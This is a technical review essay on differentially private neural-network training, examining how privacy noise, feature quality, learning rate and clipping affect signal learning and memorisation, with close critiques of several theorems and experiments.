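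High dimension can still hurt private training, as Tramèr and Boneh found when they first tried a classifier on more than ten million random features. *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection* (2022) argues more generally that people who ignore privacy noise when they choose features and architectures end up with overly complex models, and that a simpler model would have been more accurate under the same privacy guarantee.

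These findings are compatible if the number of weights is a poor measure of how much harm noise can do. In a linear model, noise in a direction perpendicular to every image's feature vector doesn't change any prediction on those images. Accordingly, a bound that Sun and colleagues quote for private linear classifiers depends on the rank of the features (the number of independent directions they span) and the length of the longest feature vector, but not on the number of weights. Neighbouring wavelets overlap, so many of the 15,552 scattering features probably carry similar information, though Tramèr and Boneh did not measure this.

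### The learning-rate experiment

Tramèr and Boneh found that the best learning rate with privacy noise was about ten times lower than the best rate without it, even with the same clipping in both cases. A lower rate helps because the noise partly cancels over many small steps. For example, sixteen steps at a rate of 1/4 move the weights as far along a constant gradient as one step at a rate of 4, but their combined noise is only a quarter as large.

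To see what this does to each model, they trained all three on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs at learning rates of 1/4, which is nearly optimal with noise, and 4, which is nearly optimal without it. They trained each model at each rate both with and without noise, and clipped the gradients in every run.

At the high learning rate, all three models learned quickly without noise, but noise severely hurt all of them. At the low rate, noise barely changed the learning curves of any of the three models. The models on scattering features still converged much faster than the end-to-end network at this rate, even without noise. The pattern was the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

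Tramèr and Boneh inferred that handcrafted features help because they make the task easy enough to learn in small steps. Noise forces private training to use a low learning rate, so the end-to-end network uses up its privacy budget before it has learned much. They proposed using an optimiser that needs fewer steps, or collecting more private data, which allows more steps for the same ε. With about ten times as much data, the end-to-end network outperformed models trained on scattering features.

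Later theory accounts for much of the pattern. In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) bound the expected loss of DP-SGD for a class of well-behaved losses. When no gradient exceeds the clipping threshold, the bound after k steps is, roughly,

(starting loss) · e^(−μηk) + (noise floor),

where the noise floor is proportional to η/(με²) when ε is small. The constant μ describes how steep the loss is at a given height above its minimum. Since ε doesn't appear in the exponential, noise doesn't slow the descent; it only determines where the descent stops. A high learning rate η gives a fast descent to a high floor, and a low one gives a slow descent to a low floor. The best rate for DP-SGD turns out to be proportional to ε. In tests with linear classifiers on two text datasets, Compagnoni and colleagues saw the same speed at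 every ε for which training converged, and divergence when ε was too small for the chosen rate.

Noise does sometimes slow training, though. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for RoBERTa, a language model, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Under four clipping settings, the runs with noise had a higher validation loss than the runs with clipping alone at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was widest at step 50 or 100 and narrowed later. So Tramèr and Boneh's curves may have nearly coincided at a low learning rate because of the particular models and rates they chose.

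Their design also can't isolate the effect of clipping. All the runs, including those without noise, clipped gradients to the same small length, so clipping could have partly caused the end-to-end network's slow progress.

### Slow convergence or weak signal?

Slow convergence sounds like a different diagnosis from a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. In the simple model with one signal, however, the two are closely linked. Without noise, moving the weights a distance D along the signal's direction takes

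D/(ηγsC)

steps. Like the signal-to-noise ratio γsn√(2ρ), this depends on γs, the share of examples that carry the signal times the share of each clipped gradient that points along it. If better features raise s from 0.01 to 0.1, noiseless training needs a tenth as many steps, and private training has ten times the ratio. Fast convergence in a run without noise is therefore indirect evidence that the signal would survive noise. In the bound by Compagnoni and colleagues, μ has the same double role: a larger μ both speeds up the descent and lowers the noise floor.

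The learning rate η, by contrast, affects only the number of steps, not the ratio. The experiment partly separates the two explanations, because at the high learning rate the end-to-end network converged quickly without noise, but the private version got worse. Faster convergence from larger steps alone therefore doesn't help private training, so better features have to provide more progress for the same amount of noise.

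A learning curve can also rise faster just because the features are larger. If every gradient in a linear model is longer than C, multiplying all the features by ten leaves the clipped gradients unchanged, but each weight update, including its noise, moves the predictions ten times as far. The model learns faster but is no better protected from noise, just as if the learning rate had gone up tenfold. This can't explain the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, because the search tuned the learning rate for each model separately. The best rates, adjusted for batch size, were 1/4 for both models on scattering features and 1/2 for the end-to-end network.

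The low-rate curves don't show whether noise would eventually have kept the end-to-end network from learning the signals it hadn't yet learned when training stopped. Those signals are missing from both the run with noise and the run without it, so the two curves can coincide either way. The signals may have been strong enough to learn with more steps, or too weak to learn in any number of steps at that budget.

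The hyper-parameter search on CIFAR-10 suggests that a shortage of training steps is not the whole problem. The search allowed 30, 60 or 120 epochs at the same total ε, and the end-to-end network did best with 30. Longer runs take more steps but must also add more noise at each one, which presumably explains why they did not do better. This evidence is weak, since the best achievable accuracy varied little with the number of epochs.

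Private least-squares regression provides cleaner evidence because it can compute its weights directly from noisy sums over the data, with no training steps, so convergence can't be the problem. This computation divides the noise in each direction by the features' variance in that direction, so the error is largest where the variance is smallest. In a ten-feature simulation in *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (2025), the lowest-variance direction had a twentieth of the variance of the highest. The average error in the weights exceeded 20, although the true weight vector had a length of about 4. Rescaling the features using public data reduced the error to below 0.5.

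The two-feature example by Sun and colleagues makes the same point for DP-SGD, since changing the learning rate or number of steps doesn't fix the problem. They also tested centring on real images by subtracting a private estimate of the average image before training a linear classifier on raw pixels. On MNIST at ε = 1, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.0%, compared with 92.9% without privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 77.2% to 84.0%, compared with 85.0% without privacy. Centring also speeds up ordinary gradient descent, so these gains again mix the two effects, but they show how much of the accuracy lost to privacy can come from the form of the features, even when the information in them stays the same.

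Preconditioning is a more direct test of the proposal to speed up convergence. A preconditioner rescales the gradient so that training moves faster along directions where the loss is shallow. Rescaling after the noise is added enlarges both signal and noise, but rescaling before clipping can raise the useful share of the clipped gradient. *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026) concludes that its method needs fewer rounds than plain private gradient descent to reach a similar trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

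Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, applied the rescaling before clipping. Preconditioners computed from public data improved accuracy on both kinds of data they tried, so the right kind of faster convergence can help. Preconditioners computed from synthetic images designed to resemble natural ones did no better than one computed from white noise. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the white-noise version did better than them under strong privacy noise. At that level, the privacy noise had removed the structure that the more elaborate preconditioners were designed to exploit.

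## How strong must a signal be for a network to learn it privately?

Tramèr and Boneh compared whole sets of features, so their results don't show how strong a single signal must be for a network to learn it despite privacy noise. Ding and colleagues derived an explicit threshold for a small network that depends on the signal strength, the number of training examples and the privacy budget. Their theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training, though the conclusion is probably true. This is because, in the range of budgets they consider, the condition privacy adds is weaker than one that ordinary training already has to meet.

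### The model

Each input has the two patches from the car example, the wheel y·v and the street ξ. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ξ is a Gaussian vector with d coordinates and no component along v. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖v‖/‖ξ‖, so at an SNR of 0.1 the street vector is ten times as long as the wheel vector.

The network has m filters that count toward +1 and m that count toward −1. Each filter takes the dot product of its weights w with each of the two patches, giving the responses w·(yv) and w·ξ. It applies the activation a(z) = max(0, z)^q, with q greater than 2, to each response z and adds the results. The network's output is the average of these sums over the +1 filters minus the average over the −1 filters, and the sign of the output is the prediction.

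Training uses noisy gradient descent, which averages the gradients of all n examples at every step and adds Gaussian noise. It resembles DP-SGD with a full batch but doesn't clip. Written out, the four-part sum for a filter's weights after t steps is

w_t = w_0 ± Γ·v/‖v‖² + Σᵢ Φᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖² − η(z₁ + … + z_t).

- w_0 is the random starting value, with standard deviation σ_0 for each weight.
- Γ is the amount of signal the filter has learned. The sign in front is plus for the +1 filters and minus for the others.
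- Φᵢ is the amount of data noise the filter has memorised from training example i.
- z₁ to z_t are the draws of privacy noise, and η is the learning rate.

Dividing by the squared lengths puts Γ and Φᵢ on the same scale. For a filter for +1, Γ = 2 means that what it has learned adds 2 to its response to the wheel, and Φᵢ = 2 means that what it has memorised adds about 2 to its response to the street in photo i.

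### What decides the outcome without privacy

The network can fit its training data by learning v, which also works on new photos, or by memorising the streets, which doesn't. (Memorisation is useless here because the street is unrelated to the label, unlike in the rare examples that a model may have to memorise.) Leaving out a factor for how badly the model currently fits each example, one step without privacy noise increases the two amounts by roughly

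- for Γ: (η/m) · (slope of a at w·v) · ‖v‖²,
- for Φᵢ: (η/(nm)) · (slope of a at w·ξᵢ) · ‖ξᵢ‖².

All the photos show the same wheel, so their contributions to Γ add up. Only photo i shows street i, so averaging over the dataset divides its contribution by n. On the other hand, the street vector is usually longer, which speeds up memorisation. The time needed to learn the signal is proportional to 1/‖v‖^q, as before, and by the same reasoning the time needed to memorise a street is proportional to n/‖ξ‖^q. The signal comes first if

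SNR^q · n > 1.

Suppose q = 3 and the SNR is 0.1. The street's greater length speeds up memorisation by a factor of 1,000, and averaging over n photos slows it by a factor of n. The network therefore learns the wheel first if it trains on more than about 1,000 photos. With 50,000 photos, an SNR of 0.027 is enough.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that this threshold is correct for ordinary gradient descent, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Training can make the training loss arbitrarily small on either side of the threshold, but it can make the test loss arbitrarily small only when the signal is above it. Otherwise, the test loss stays at a constant level.

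### What the theorems add for privacy

Ding and colleagues added privacy noise to this analysis. One example can change the average gradient by about (‖v‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(nm), and the noise must be proportional to that amount divided by ε. Since noise accumulates in proportion to the number of steps T under a fixed budget, it changes a filter's response to the wheel over the whole run by a random amount of about

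ηT · ‖v‖(‖v‖ + ‖ξ‖)/(mnε),

again apart from constants and logarithms. Too much of it would drown out the small starting response from which the filter has to learn.

Their first theorem states that the network learns the signal if

SNR · nε ≥ 1 and SNR^q · n ≥ 1.

At least one filter for each class then reaches Γ = 2, while every Φᵢ stays near the size of the starting response. The second theorem states that the network memorises data noise if

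ε/SNR ≥ 1 and 1/(SNR^q · n) ≥ 1.

For every training example, some filter then reaches Φᵢ = 2, while Γ stays small. The training loss can still become very low, but the test loss is at least 0.1. In all four conditions, the 1 stands for a constant times logarithmic factors, and both theorems hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

Each theorem combines the condition on SNR^q · n from ordinary training with a new condition that contains ε. Ding and colleagues infer that private training can miss a signal that ordinary training would learn, because SNR · nε may be too small even when SNR^q · n is large enough. They also infer that private training memorises data noise whenever ordinary training does, unless ε is impractically small.

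### The new condition follows from the old one

The following check is not in the paper. Ding and colleagues assume that ε is at least 1/√n. If the ordinary condition holds, then SNR is at least n^(−1/q). Multiplying these together gives

SNR · nε ≥ n^(−1/q) · n · n^(−1/2) = n^(1/2 − 1/q).

The exponent is positive because q is greater than 2, so the right-hand side is greater than 1 and grows with n. Any signal that is strong enough for ordinary training therefore meets the privacy condition as well, apart from constants and logarithms. For q = 3 and 50,000 examples, the smallest SNR that each condition allows is:

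| ε | Ordinary condition | Privacy condition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.027 | 0.0000025 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.00002 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0045 (1/√n) | 0.027 | 0.0045 |

The privacy condition would matter only if ε were below about 0.0007, less than a sixth of the smallest value the paper allows.

The mistake seems to come from comparing the two quantities with each other instead of with 1. Ding and colleagues note that SNR · nε is the smaller quantity when ε is between 1/√n and SNR^(q−1), and conclude that a stricter privacy budget then requires a higher SNR. But the smaller quantity can still be much larger than 1. For q = 3, SNR · nε is at least n^(1/4) throughout that range, which is about 15 for 50,000 examples.

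Constants could still create a gap near ε = 1/√n, where the margin is only a factor of six at this n. For q = 3, the proof's exact privacy threshold is about 21 times a logarithm, divided by a constant the paper doesn't specify. But at ε = 1, SNR · nε is at least 1,357, so a gap is unlikely.

In the second theorem, too, the new condition adds nothing. If ordinary training memorises, the SNR is at most n^(−1/q), which is less than 1, and the theorem requires ε to be at least 1. The ratio ε/SNR is then automatically greater than 1. Without that requirement, private training could avoid memorisation when ε is below the SNR, and hence below n^(−1/q), or 0.027 in the example. (The paper gives this limit as n^(−q), which appears to be a slip.)

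### Starting weights

A further problem lies in the theorem's assumptions about the starting weights. For signal learning, σ_0 must be at least (nε)^(−1/q)/‖v‖ and at most (nε)^(−1−1/q)/‖ξ‖, among other limits. No σ_0 satisfies both unless

SNR ≥ nε,

apart from logarithms. With 50,000 examples and ε = 1, the signal would have to be 50,000 times as long as the data noise. As stated, the first theorem doesn't cover weak signals at all.

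One step of the proof uses a smaller lower limit for σ_0, (nε)^(−1−1/q)/‖v‖. This lower limit would relax the requirement to an SNR of at least 1, but the step fails when the starting weights are that small.

The upper limit also enters the bound on the test loss, which contains the term exp((nε)^(−1−1/q)). Because (nε)^(−1−1/q) is positive, the term is greater than 1, so the bound can't show that the test loss is small. An earlier line of the proof supports a much smaller term, roughly exp(−(nε)^(2+2/q)), but only under the same restriction on σ_0.

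The proof's ingredients do suggest a condition in which privacy matters. Early in training, the slope of the activation at the wheel is about (σ_0‖v‖)^(q−1). Dividing the signal that a filter learns at this slope by the accumulated privacy noise gives, for an SNR below 1, roughly

(σ_0‖v‖)^(q−1) · SNR · nε.

If this quantity is well below 1, noise swamps the filter's starting response before the filter learns anything. The published condition leaves out the factor in front, which is small when the starting weights are small.

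Take q = 3 and an SNR of 0.1, for which ordinary training needs about 1,000 examples. If the starting response to the wheel is 0.01, private training at ε = 1 needs about 100,000. Larger starting weights help, but only until the network also responds strongly to the streets. At a starting response of 1 to the street and 0.1 to the wheel, the requirement falls to 1,000 examples at ε = 1 and 5,000 at ε = 0.2. With the largest reasonable starting weights, the condition becomes

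SNR^q · nε ≥ 1,

which is stricter than the ordinary condition whenever ε is below 1.

The earlier model with one signal gives a similar result for training with clipping. At the start, each patch contributes to the gradient in proportion to its length to the power q. If clipping shortens the gradient to length C, the share s that points along a weak signal is about SNR^q, regardless of the size of the starting weights. When every example carries the signal, the ratio of signal to privacy noise is ns√(2ρ), or SNR^q · n√(2ρ). If a ratio of 1 is enough, then with 50,000 examples and q = 3, the SNR must be about 0.046 at ε = 1 and 0.078 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.027 without privacy.

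These estimates are unproven and ignore constants that could be large. They support the claim that private training needs a stronger signal, though the increase is modest at common privacy budgets, at less than twofold for ε = 1 and nearly threefold for ε = 0.2. They also assume that privacy noise only hurts learning, but in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that it can improve test accuracy in a nearly identical model.

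### How much can a private model memorise?

The definition of differential privacy limits the second theorem in a way that doesn't depend on the details of the network. Suppose a filter responds strongly to the street in one photo in 99% of the training runs that include the photo, but in only 1% of the runs that leave it out. Anyone with the model and the photo could then tell with high confidence whether the photo was in the training data. The guarantee requires

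0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ,

so ε must be at least about 4.6. Such clear memorisation is impossible at ε = 1, where a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 73%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose requirement that ε be at least 1 omits constants and logarithmic factors. But it means those factors matter, and the theorem describes private training with a loose privacy budget. At a strict budget, a network that fails to learn the signal probably learns very little at all, and its training loss stays high too.

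### The synthetic test

Ding and colleagues generated data from their model with d = 1,000, and trained a network with m = 10 and q = 3 for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. They compared ordinary training with noisy gradient descent at ε = 5, 1 and 0.2, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Throughout each run, they tracked the filters' largest response to the signal and to the data noise in any training example.

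At an SNR of 0.6, the response to the signal followed nearly the same path at ε = 5 and ε = 1 as it did without privacy. When ε fell to 0.2, the response to data noise no longer stayed below the response to the signal. Raising the SNR to 3 restored signal learning at ε = 0.2. At an SNR of 0.2, data noise dominated both without privacy and at all three privacy budgets.

This pattern fits the claim that a stricter budget requires a stronger signal. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's threshold, because both conditions depend on the number of training examples, n, which the paper doesn't state. The experiment also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because for q = 3 the dimension d must be at least about m⁴n⁴, which exceeds 1,000 for any n when m = 10.

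The paper's measure of memorisation also picks up privacy noise. A filter's response to a training street includes the street's overlap with the noise accumulated in the filter. This overlap is random and would be just as large for a street the network has never seen. At ε = 0.2, it may account for most of what the paper calls memorisation. If the noise really provided that level of privacy, the trained network could raise someone's estimate of the chance that a photo was in the training data from 50% to at most 55%, so it could memorise little about any individual photo.

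Random overlap could produce the reported reversal between SNR 0.6 and SNR 3. Filters that consist entirely of privacy noise have learned nothing, and their response to a patch is random, with a typical size proportional to the patch's length. With 20 filters and 1,000 training examples, the largest response to the data noise is the maximum of 20,000 random numbers, while the largest response to the signal is the maximum of only 20. If the two patches were equally long, the first maximum would be about twice the second. The data noise would therefore seem to dominate at an SNR of 0.6, and the signal at an SNR of 3.

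Ding and colleagues also report that at an SNR of 0.2 and ε = 0.2, private training increased the response to data noise in filters that add to the opposite class's score, while ordinary training left it unchanged. They interpret this as amplified memorisation, but random overlap would have the same effect. Measuring the responses to new streets as well would distinguish the two explanations. Test accuracy would show whether the network had learned a usable signal.

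### The test on CIFAR-10

In a test on real images, Ding and colleagues added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the CIFAR-10 training images and left the test images clean. They trained a ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network, with noisy gradient descent for 100 epochs in batches of 1,000. At every privacy budget ε, accuracy was higher when the training images had less noise. Accuracy also fell as ε decreased, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNR).

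One would expect the first result even without privacy, because noisy images are harder to learn from and the training and test images also differed. The second result is more informative. If privacy and image noise did independent damage, a stricter privacy budget would reduce accuracy by about the same amount at every SNR. The reduction was larger at low SNR, which suggests that the two kinds of noise compound each other, consistent with the estimates above.

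The experiment doesn't separate the possible reasons for this. Pixel noise lengthens the background vector, which lowers the useful share of each gradient, but it also obscures the edges and textures the network uses to build its features. The experiment also doesn't show that better features would restore the lost accuracy, because it only added noise to the images and didn't test clearer ones.

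### What changes with clipping

Ding and colleagues assume that no gradient is clipped. This assumption affects the privacy guarantee, and it leaves the trade-off in choosing a clipping threshold out of the accuracy analysis.

DP-SGD normally limits each record's influence by clipping its gradient. Ding and colleagues instead prove that if the data come from their two-patch distribution, all gradients probably stay below a certain length, and they set the noise accordingly. Their training procedure is then (ε, δ)-differentially private with high probability over the draw of the dataset, whereas the usual guarantee covers every dataset, including one with a very unusual record. A photo with an exceptionally bright background could have a longer gradient than the noise can hide, and its owner would have less protection than ε suggests. A practitioner couldn't rely on this guarantee, since nobody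 can verify that real photographs follow the two-patch distribution.

Xu and Chen do include clipping, in a similar two-patch model with the ordinary ReLU. For a signal u that appears in a fraction γ of the examples, their upper bound on the test loss contains a privacy term proportional to

m / (Λ · γ · FNR).

The feature-to-noise ratio FNR is ‖u‖/σ_n, the signal strength divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The clipping factor Λ is C divided by the combined length of the signal and the data noise. Since σ_n is proportional to C√T/(nε) for a fixed δ, C cancels, and for a weak signal the term becomes roughly

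m√T / (γ · SNR · nε).

This substitution is not in the paper, but it brings back SNR · nε, which now has to exceed m√T/γ rather than 1. With m = 10, 1,000 steps and a signal in every example (γ = 1), the threshold is about 316, so 50,000 examples at ε = 1 require an SNR of about 0.006, ignoring constants. If only a tenth of the examples contain the signal, the required SNR is ten times as high.

Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, which matters because a large upper bound doesn't prove that the loss is actually high. After the same substitution, the lower bound contains a privacy term proportional to C²T/(γ · (SNR · nε)²), minus an error of order 1/(γ√n). When the privacy term is larger than the error, some loss is unavoidable for this network and training method, and it increases as the signal gets weaker or the privacy budget gets stricter. The lower bound therefore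 supports the need for stronger signals more directly than the theorem by Ding and colleagues does. But both of Xu and Chen's bounds assume that the signal strength is at least a large constant times σ_n, so they don't cover signals that start out below the privacy noise.

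## Can privacy noise help a network learn a signal?

Privacy noise can help at least one small network learn a signal. Shi and colleagues study data whose signal is too weak for ordinary gradient descent to learn. Ordinary gradient descent memorises the streets in the training photos and misclassifies at least 11% of new photos, while noisy gradient descent, stopped early, misclassifies at most 1%.

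### A network with a flat region

The data again consist of a wheel patch and a street patch. What differs from the network of Ding and colleagues is the activation, a Huberized ReLU. For a filter's response z to a patch, it equals

- 0 if z is negative,
- z^q / (qκ^(q−1)) if z is between 0 and κ,
- z − κ + κ/q if z is above κ,

with q at least 3. Its slope is (z/κ)^(q−1) up to the threshold κ and 1 beyond it. The function is therefore almost flat near zero and behaves like an ordinary ReLU further out. The weights start so small that no filter's response to either patch reaches κ.

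Suppose q = 3, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0.01, and a filter starts with a response of κ/10 to a street. Its response to the wheel is typically about κ/1,000, because the wheel vector is a hundredth as long. The slopes are 0.01 for the street and 0.000001 for the wheel. With 50,000 photos, the network takes about 20 times as long to learn the wheel as to memorise a street.

Beyond κ both slopes are 1, and the street's only remaining advantage is its greater length. The response to the wheel now grows n · SNR² times as fast as the response to any single street, or five times as fast in this example, so a filter that gets past κ learns the signal first.

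This comparison of growth rates is not in the paper, but it reproduces the range in which the result holds. Apart from constants and logarithms, Shi and colleagues require

n^(1/q) ≤ 1/SNR ≤ √n.

For q = 3 and 50,000 photos, privacy noise can help only if the SNR is between about 0.0045 and 0.027. Above that range, ordinary training learns the signal without the noise. Below it, memorisation is faster than learning the signal, even when both slopes are 1.

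### How the noise gets a filter past the threshold

1. Over t steps, the privacy noise changes a filter's response to the wheel by a random amount of about ησ_n‖u‖√t, where η is the learning rate, σ_n the standard deviation of the noise at each step and ‖u‖ the signal strength.
2. After roughly κ²/(ησ_n‖u‖)² steps, the response of some filters exceeds κ. The noise contains no information about wheels. It works because there are many filters, and some of them happen to move in a useful direction.
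3. For those filters the slope is now 1, so every photo with a matching label adds a full-sized push towards the wheel, and the pushes accumulate. In ordinary training, by contrast, the response to the wheel stays near its starting size throughout.
4. Training stops after about m/(η‖u‖²) steps, where m is the number of filters per class. By then the learned signal outweighs the accumulated noise. Further steps would weaken the privacy guarantee and add more noise.

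The two theorems evaluate the methods at different points in training. The 11% bound for ordinary training applies only after the network has memorised the streets, whereas the result for noisy training allows early stopping. For earlier steps of ordinary training, Shi and colleagues prove only that the test loss is at least 0.1, which is compatible with few errors. Stopping early probably wouldn't help, though, because under ordinary training the network's response to the wheel never grows.

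The privacy budget is a result of the theorem, not a free choice. Shi and colleagues use about as much noise as their proof tolerates, and for an SNR below 1 the guarantee is then

ε = constant · m³ log(2/δ) / (n² SNR⁴).

With 50,000 photos, m = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the unknown constant set to 1, ε is about 9 at an SNR of 0.027 and about 490 at 0.01. The absolute values mean little without the constant, but ε rises as the SNR falls, so the privacy guarantee is weaker when the noise helps the network learn a weaker signal.

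### The simulation

Shi and colleagues also trained the network on 1,000 synthetic examples with d = 2,000 coordinates per patch. The network had m = 100 filters, and they used a learning rate of 0.1 and privacy noise of σ_n = 0.01 (which they call σ_b). They fixed the signal strength at 1 and varied σ_p, the standard deviation of the data noise in each coordinate.

| Data noise σ_p | SNR | Accuracy of ordinary training | Accuracy of noisy training |
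|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 75% | 95% |

For q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the predicted range is about 0.03 to 0.1, so noise helped where the theory predicts it should. The proof requires d to be at least a large constant times m⁴n², which is 10¹⁴ for these values of m and n, so the effect evidently also occurs in dimensions far below those the proof covers.

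The simulation also supports the case for better features. Noisy training improved from 95% to 100% as the SNR rose from 0.045 to 0.075, and at 0.22 noise could not improve the result any further. Noise partly made up for a weak signal, but training with and without noise both worked better when the signal was stronger.

The paper gives the noise level of the simulation but no ε, which can be estimated from its formulas for σ_p = 0.5. The stopping time m/(η‖u‖²) is 1,000 steps, for which the paper's privacy lemma gives ε ≈ 236 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even 100 steps would give ε ≈ 42. The lemma overestimates the privacy loss in places, for instance by treating every filter as active on every patch. But even if the loss per step were only a sixth as large, 1,000 steps would still give ε ≈ 60, at which the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

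Reaching ε = 3 in the same number of steps would take 12 to 30 times as much noise, and a rough calculation suggests that this would eliminate the gain. In 1,000 steps at this learning rate, the learned response to the wheel can reach at most about 0.5. With 12 times the noise, the network's random response to a new street would typically be about 0.7, even after averaging over all the filters. More examples would help at a fixed privacy budget, but more training steps wouldn't.

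Like Ding and colleagues, Shi and colleagues leave out clipping, so their privacy guarantee holds only for data from the assumed distribution. The benefit could still survive clipping. In the flat region, the share s of a clipped gradient that points towards the wheel is about SNR^q. Once both slopes are 1, it is about SNR. For q = 3 and an SNR of 0.01, s would rise from 0.000001 to 0.01, the kind of improvement that better features are supposed to bring. Nobody has yet proved or tested this for DP-SGD with clipping. Shi and colleagues write that their SNR conditions are "not intended to guide practice"; they aimed to show that privacy can improve accuracy in some cases.

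### Does the gain need privacy noise?

The noise helps at the very start of training. With the learning rate and noise level in the theorem on test error, filters pass κ within a bounded number of steps, however large the dataset. Adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian starting weights for a few steps is nearly the same as drawing larger starting weights, which leaves open whether ordinary training would do just as well from there.

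The growth rates suggest that larger starting weights might help in the same way as the noise. Many filters would begin beyond κ, where the signal grows faster than the memory of any street, and no further noise would disturb them. An ordinary ReLU has no flat region, and Xu and Chen rely on an earlier theorem in which a ReLU network trained without privacy learns its signal. But noise in later steps might also help in ways that larger starting weights would not, such as by interfering with memorisation. The theorem on ordinary training doesn't settle the question because it assumes small starting weights, and the simulation compares the two methods without varying those weights. The question is still open, but it would be easy to test. If larger weights are enough, private training could use them too without weakening privacy, since starting weights don't depend on the data.

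The evidence that other kinds of noise can prevent memorisation is firmer. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same type of data and a squared ReLU, but flips a small random share of the training labels at every step. Flipping a photo's label reverses its effect on the weights, which undoes some of what the network has memorised about that photo's street. The network keeps learning the signal because all the photos share it and most labels are correct at any step.

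They prove this for an SNR below about 1/√n, where the signal is too weak for even Shi and colleagues' result to apply. In this range, ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 24%. With label flipping, the error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is much larger than n². The training loss stays high, as expected with wrong labels. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images. Label flipping gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and the gap widened as the image noise increased.

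Flipping labels in this way provides no privacy guarantee. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work on another alternative, sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It too suppresses early memorisation, but it requires two gradient computations per step. A fair test of whether privacy noise improves accuracy would therefore compare it with ordinary training that uses one of these methods, as well as with plain gradient descent.

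The flat region is not necessarily just an artefact of an unusual activation. These theoretical models keep the second layer fixed, and Huang and colleagues chose the squared ReLU because they expect it to mimic an ordinary ReLU network that trains both layers at once. When both layers start small, each slows the other's learning. Real networks may therefore have similar slow starts, and random noise might help some of them learn faster.

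### Why other analyses find harm

Three analyses of similar two-layer networks reach different conclusions about privacy noise:

| | Shi and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Xu and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Flat up to κ, then linear | Power of q throughout | Ordinary ReLU |
| Signal | SNR between about 1/√n and n^(−1/q) | SNR below about n^(−1/q), in the memorisation theorem | ‖u‖ well above σ_p and σ_n |
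| Dimension d | At least about m⁴n² | At least about m⁴n⁴ for q = 3 | At least about log n |
| Clipping | No | No | Yes |
| Training time | Stops at about m/(η‖u‖²) steps | Stops before noise outgrows the starting responses | No early stopping; the privacy error grows like √T |
| Conclusion | Noise can help | Memorisation persists | Noise harms |

Shi and colleagues say their work differs from that of Ding and colleagues in its moderate SNR. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memorisation theorem covers every SNR below n^(−1/q), including the range where Shi and colleagues find a benefit.

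The activation and the stopping time explain more. Ding and colleagues limit the number of steps, which keeps the accumulated noise about as small as the starting responses, so the noise can't move the filter far. Even if it could, the wheel would gain little in their network. Noise raises the response to a long street vector more than the response to a short wheel vector, and with a pure power activation, the larger response always has the steeper slope. In the network of Shi and colleagues, the slope stops rising at κ, so the response to the wheel can catch up.

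Xu and Chen reconcile the results differently. They accept that noise can help in high dimensions, and say that their own result, in which noise damages what the network learns, concerns "moderate dimensions". Their formal condition sets only a minimum for d, so it doesn't exclude high dimensions. But they also assume that the privacy noise σ_n is no larger than the data noise σ_p in each coordinate. In the theorem of Shi and colleagues, d is so large that a street vector of moderate length has tiny coordinates, and the theorem's conditions imply that σ_n exceeds σ_p. Because of this difference in dimension, no dataset and noise level can satisfy both theorems.

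However, dimension doesn't explain the simulation, where noise helped even though d was only 2,000 and σ_n was at most a tenth of σ_p, as Xu and Chen assume. The flat region is the more likely reason, because a ReLU network has no such region for noise to overcome. The simulation also doesn't strictly contradict Xu and Chen, who bound the loss of private training but don't prove that ordinary training would do better on the same data. They acknowledge that randomness sometimes improves a model, so they state their lower bound for the average over many runs.

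Xu and Chen's own simulation used a ReLU network with 32 filters per class, clipping at C = 2 and very little data noise. They varied the signal strength from 0 to 21 and the privacy noise from 0 to 4, and found a sharp boundary between "benign" and harmful noise. Benign here means only that the noise doesn't reduce accuracy. The boundary is sharp because accuracy counts only whether each prediction is right. Increasing the noise can shrink the margins of correct predictions without changing the predictions themselves, until a small further increase changes many of them at once.

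## Which classes and groups lose the most accuracy?

Privacy noise does the most harm to signals that appear in few examples, so private training should reduce accuracy more for some classes and groups of people than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this uneven loss in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, several years before the theorems on small networks.

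In their clearest experiment, they reduced the eights in MNIST's training set to 500, against about 6,000 images of each other digit. A small convolutional network trained without privacy recognised 97% of the eights in the test set and 99% of the twos. With private training at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 98% on the twos but fell to 77% on the eights.

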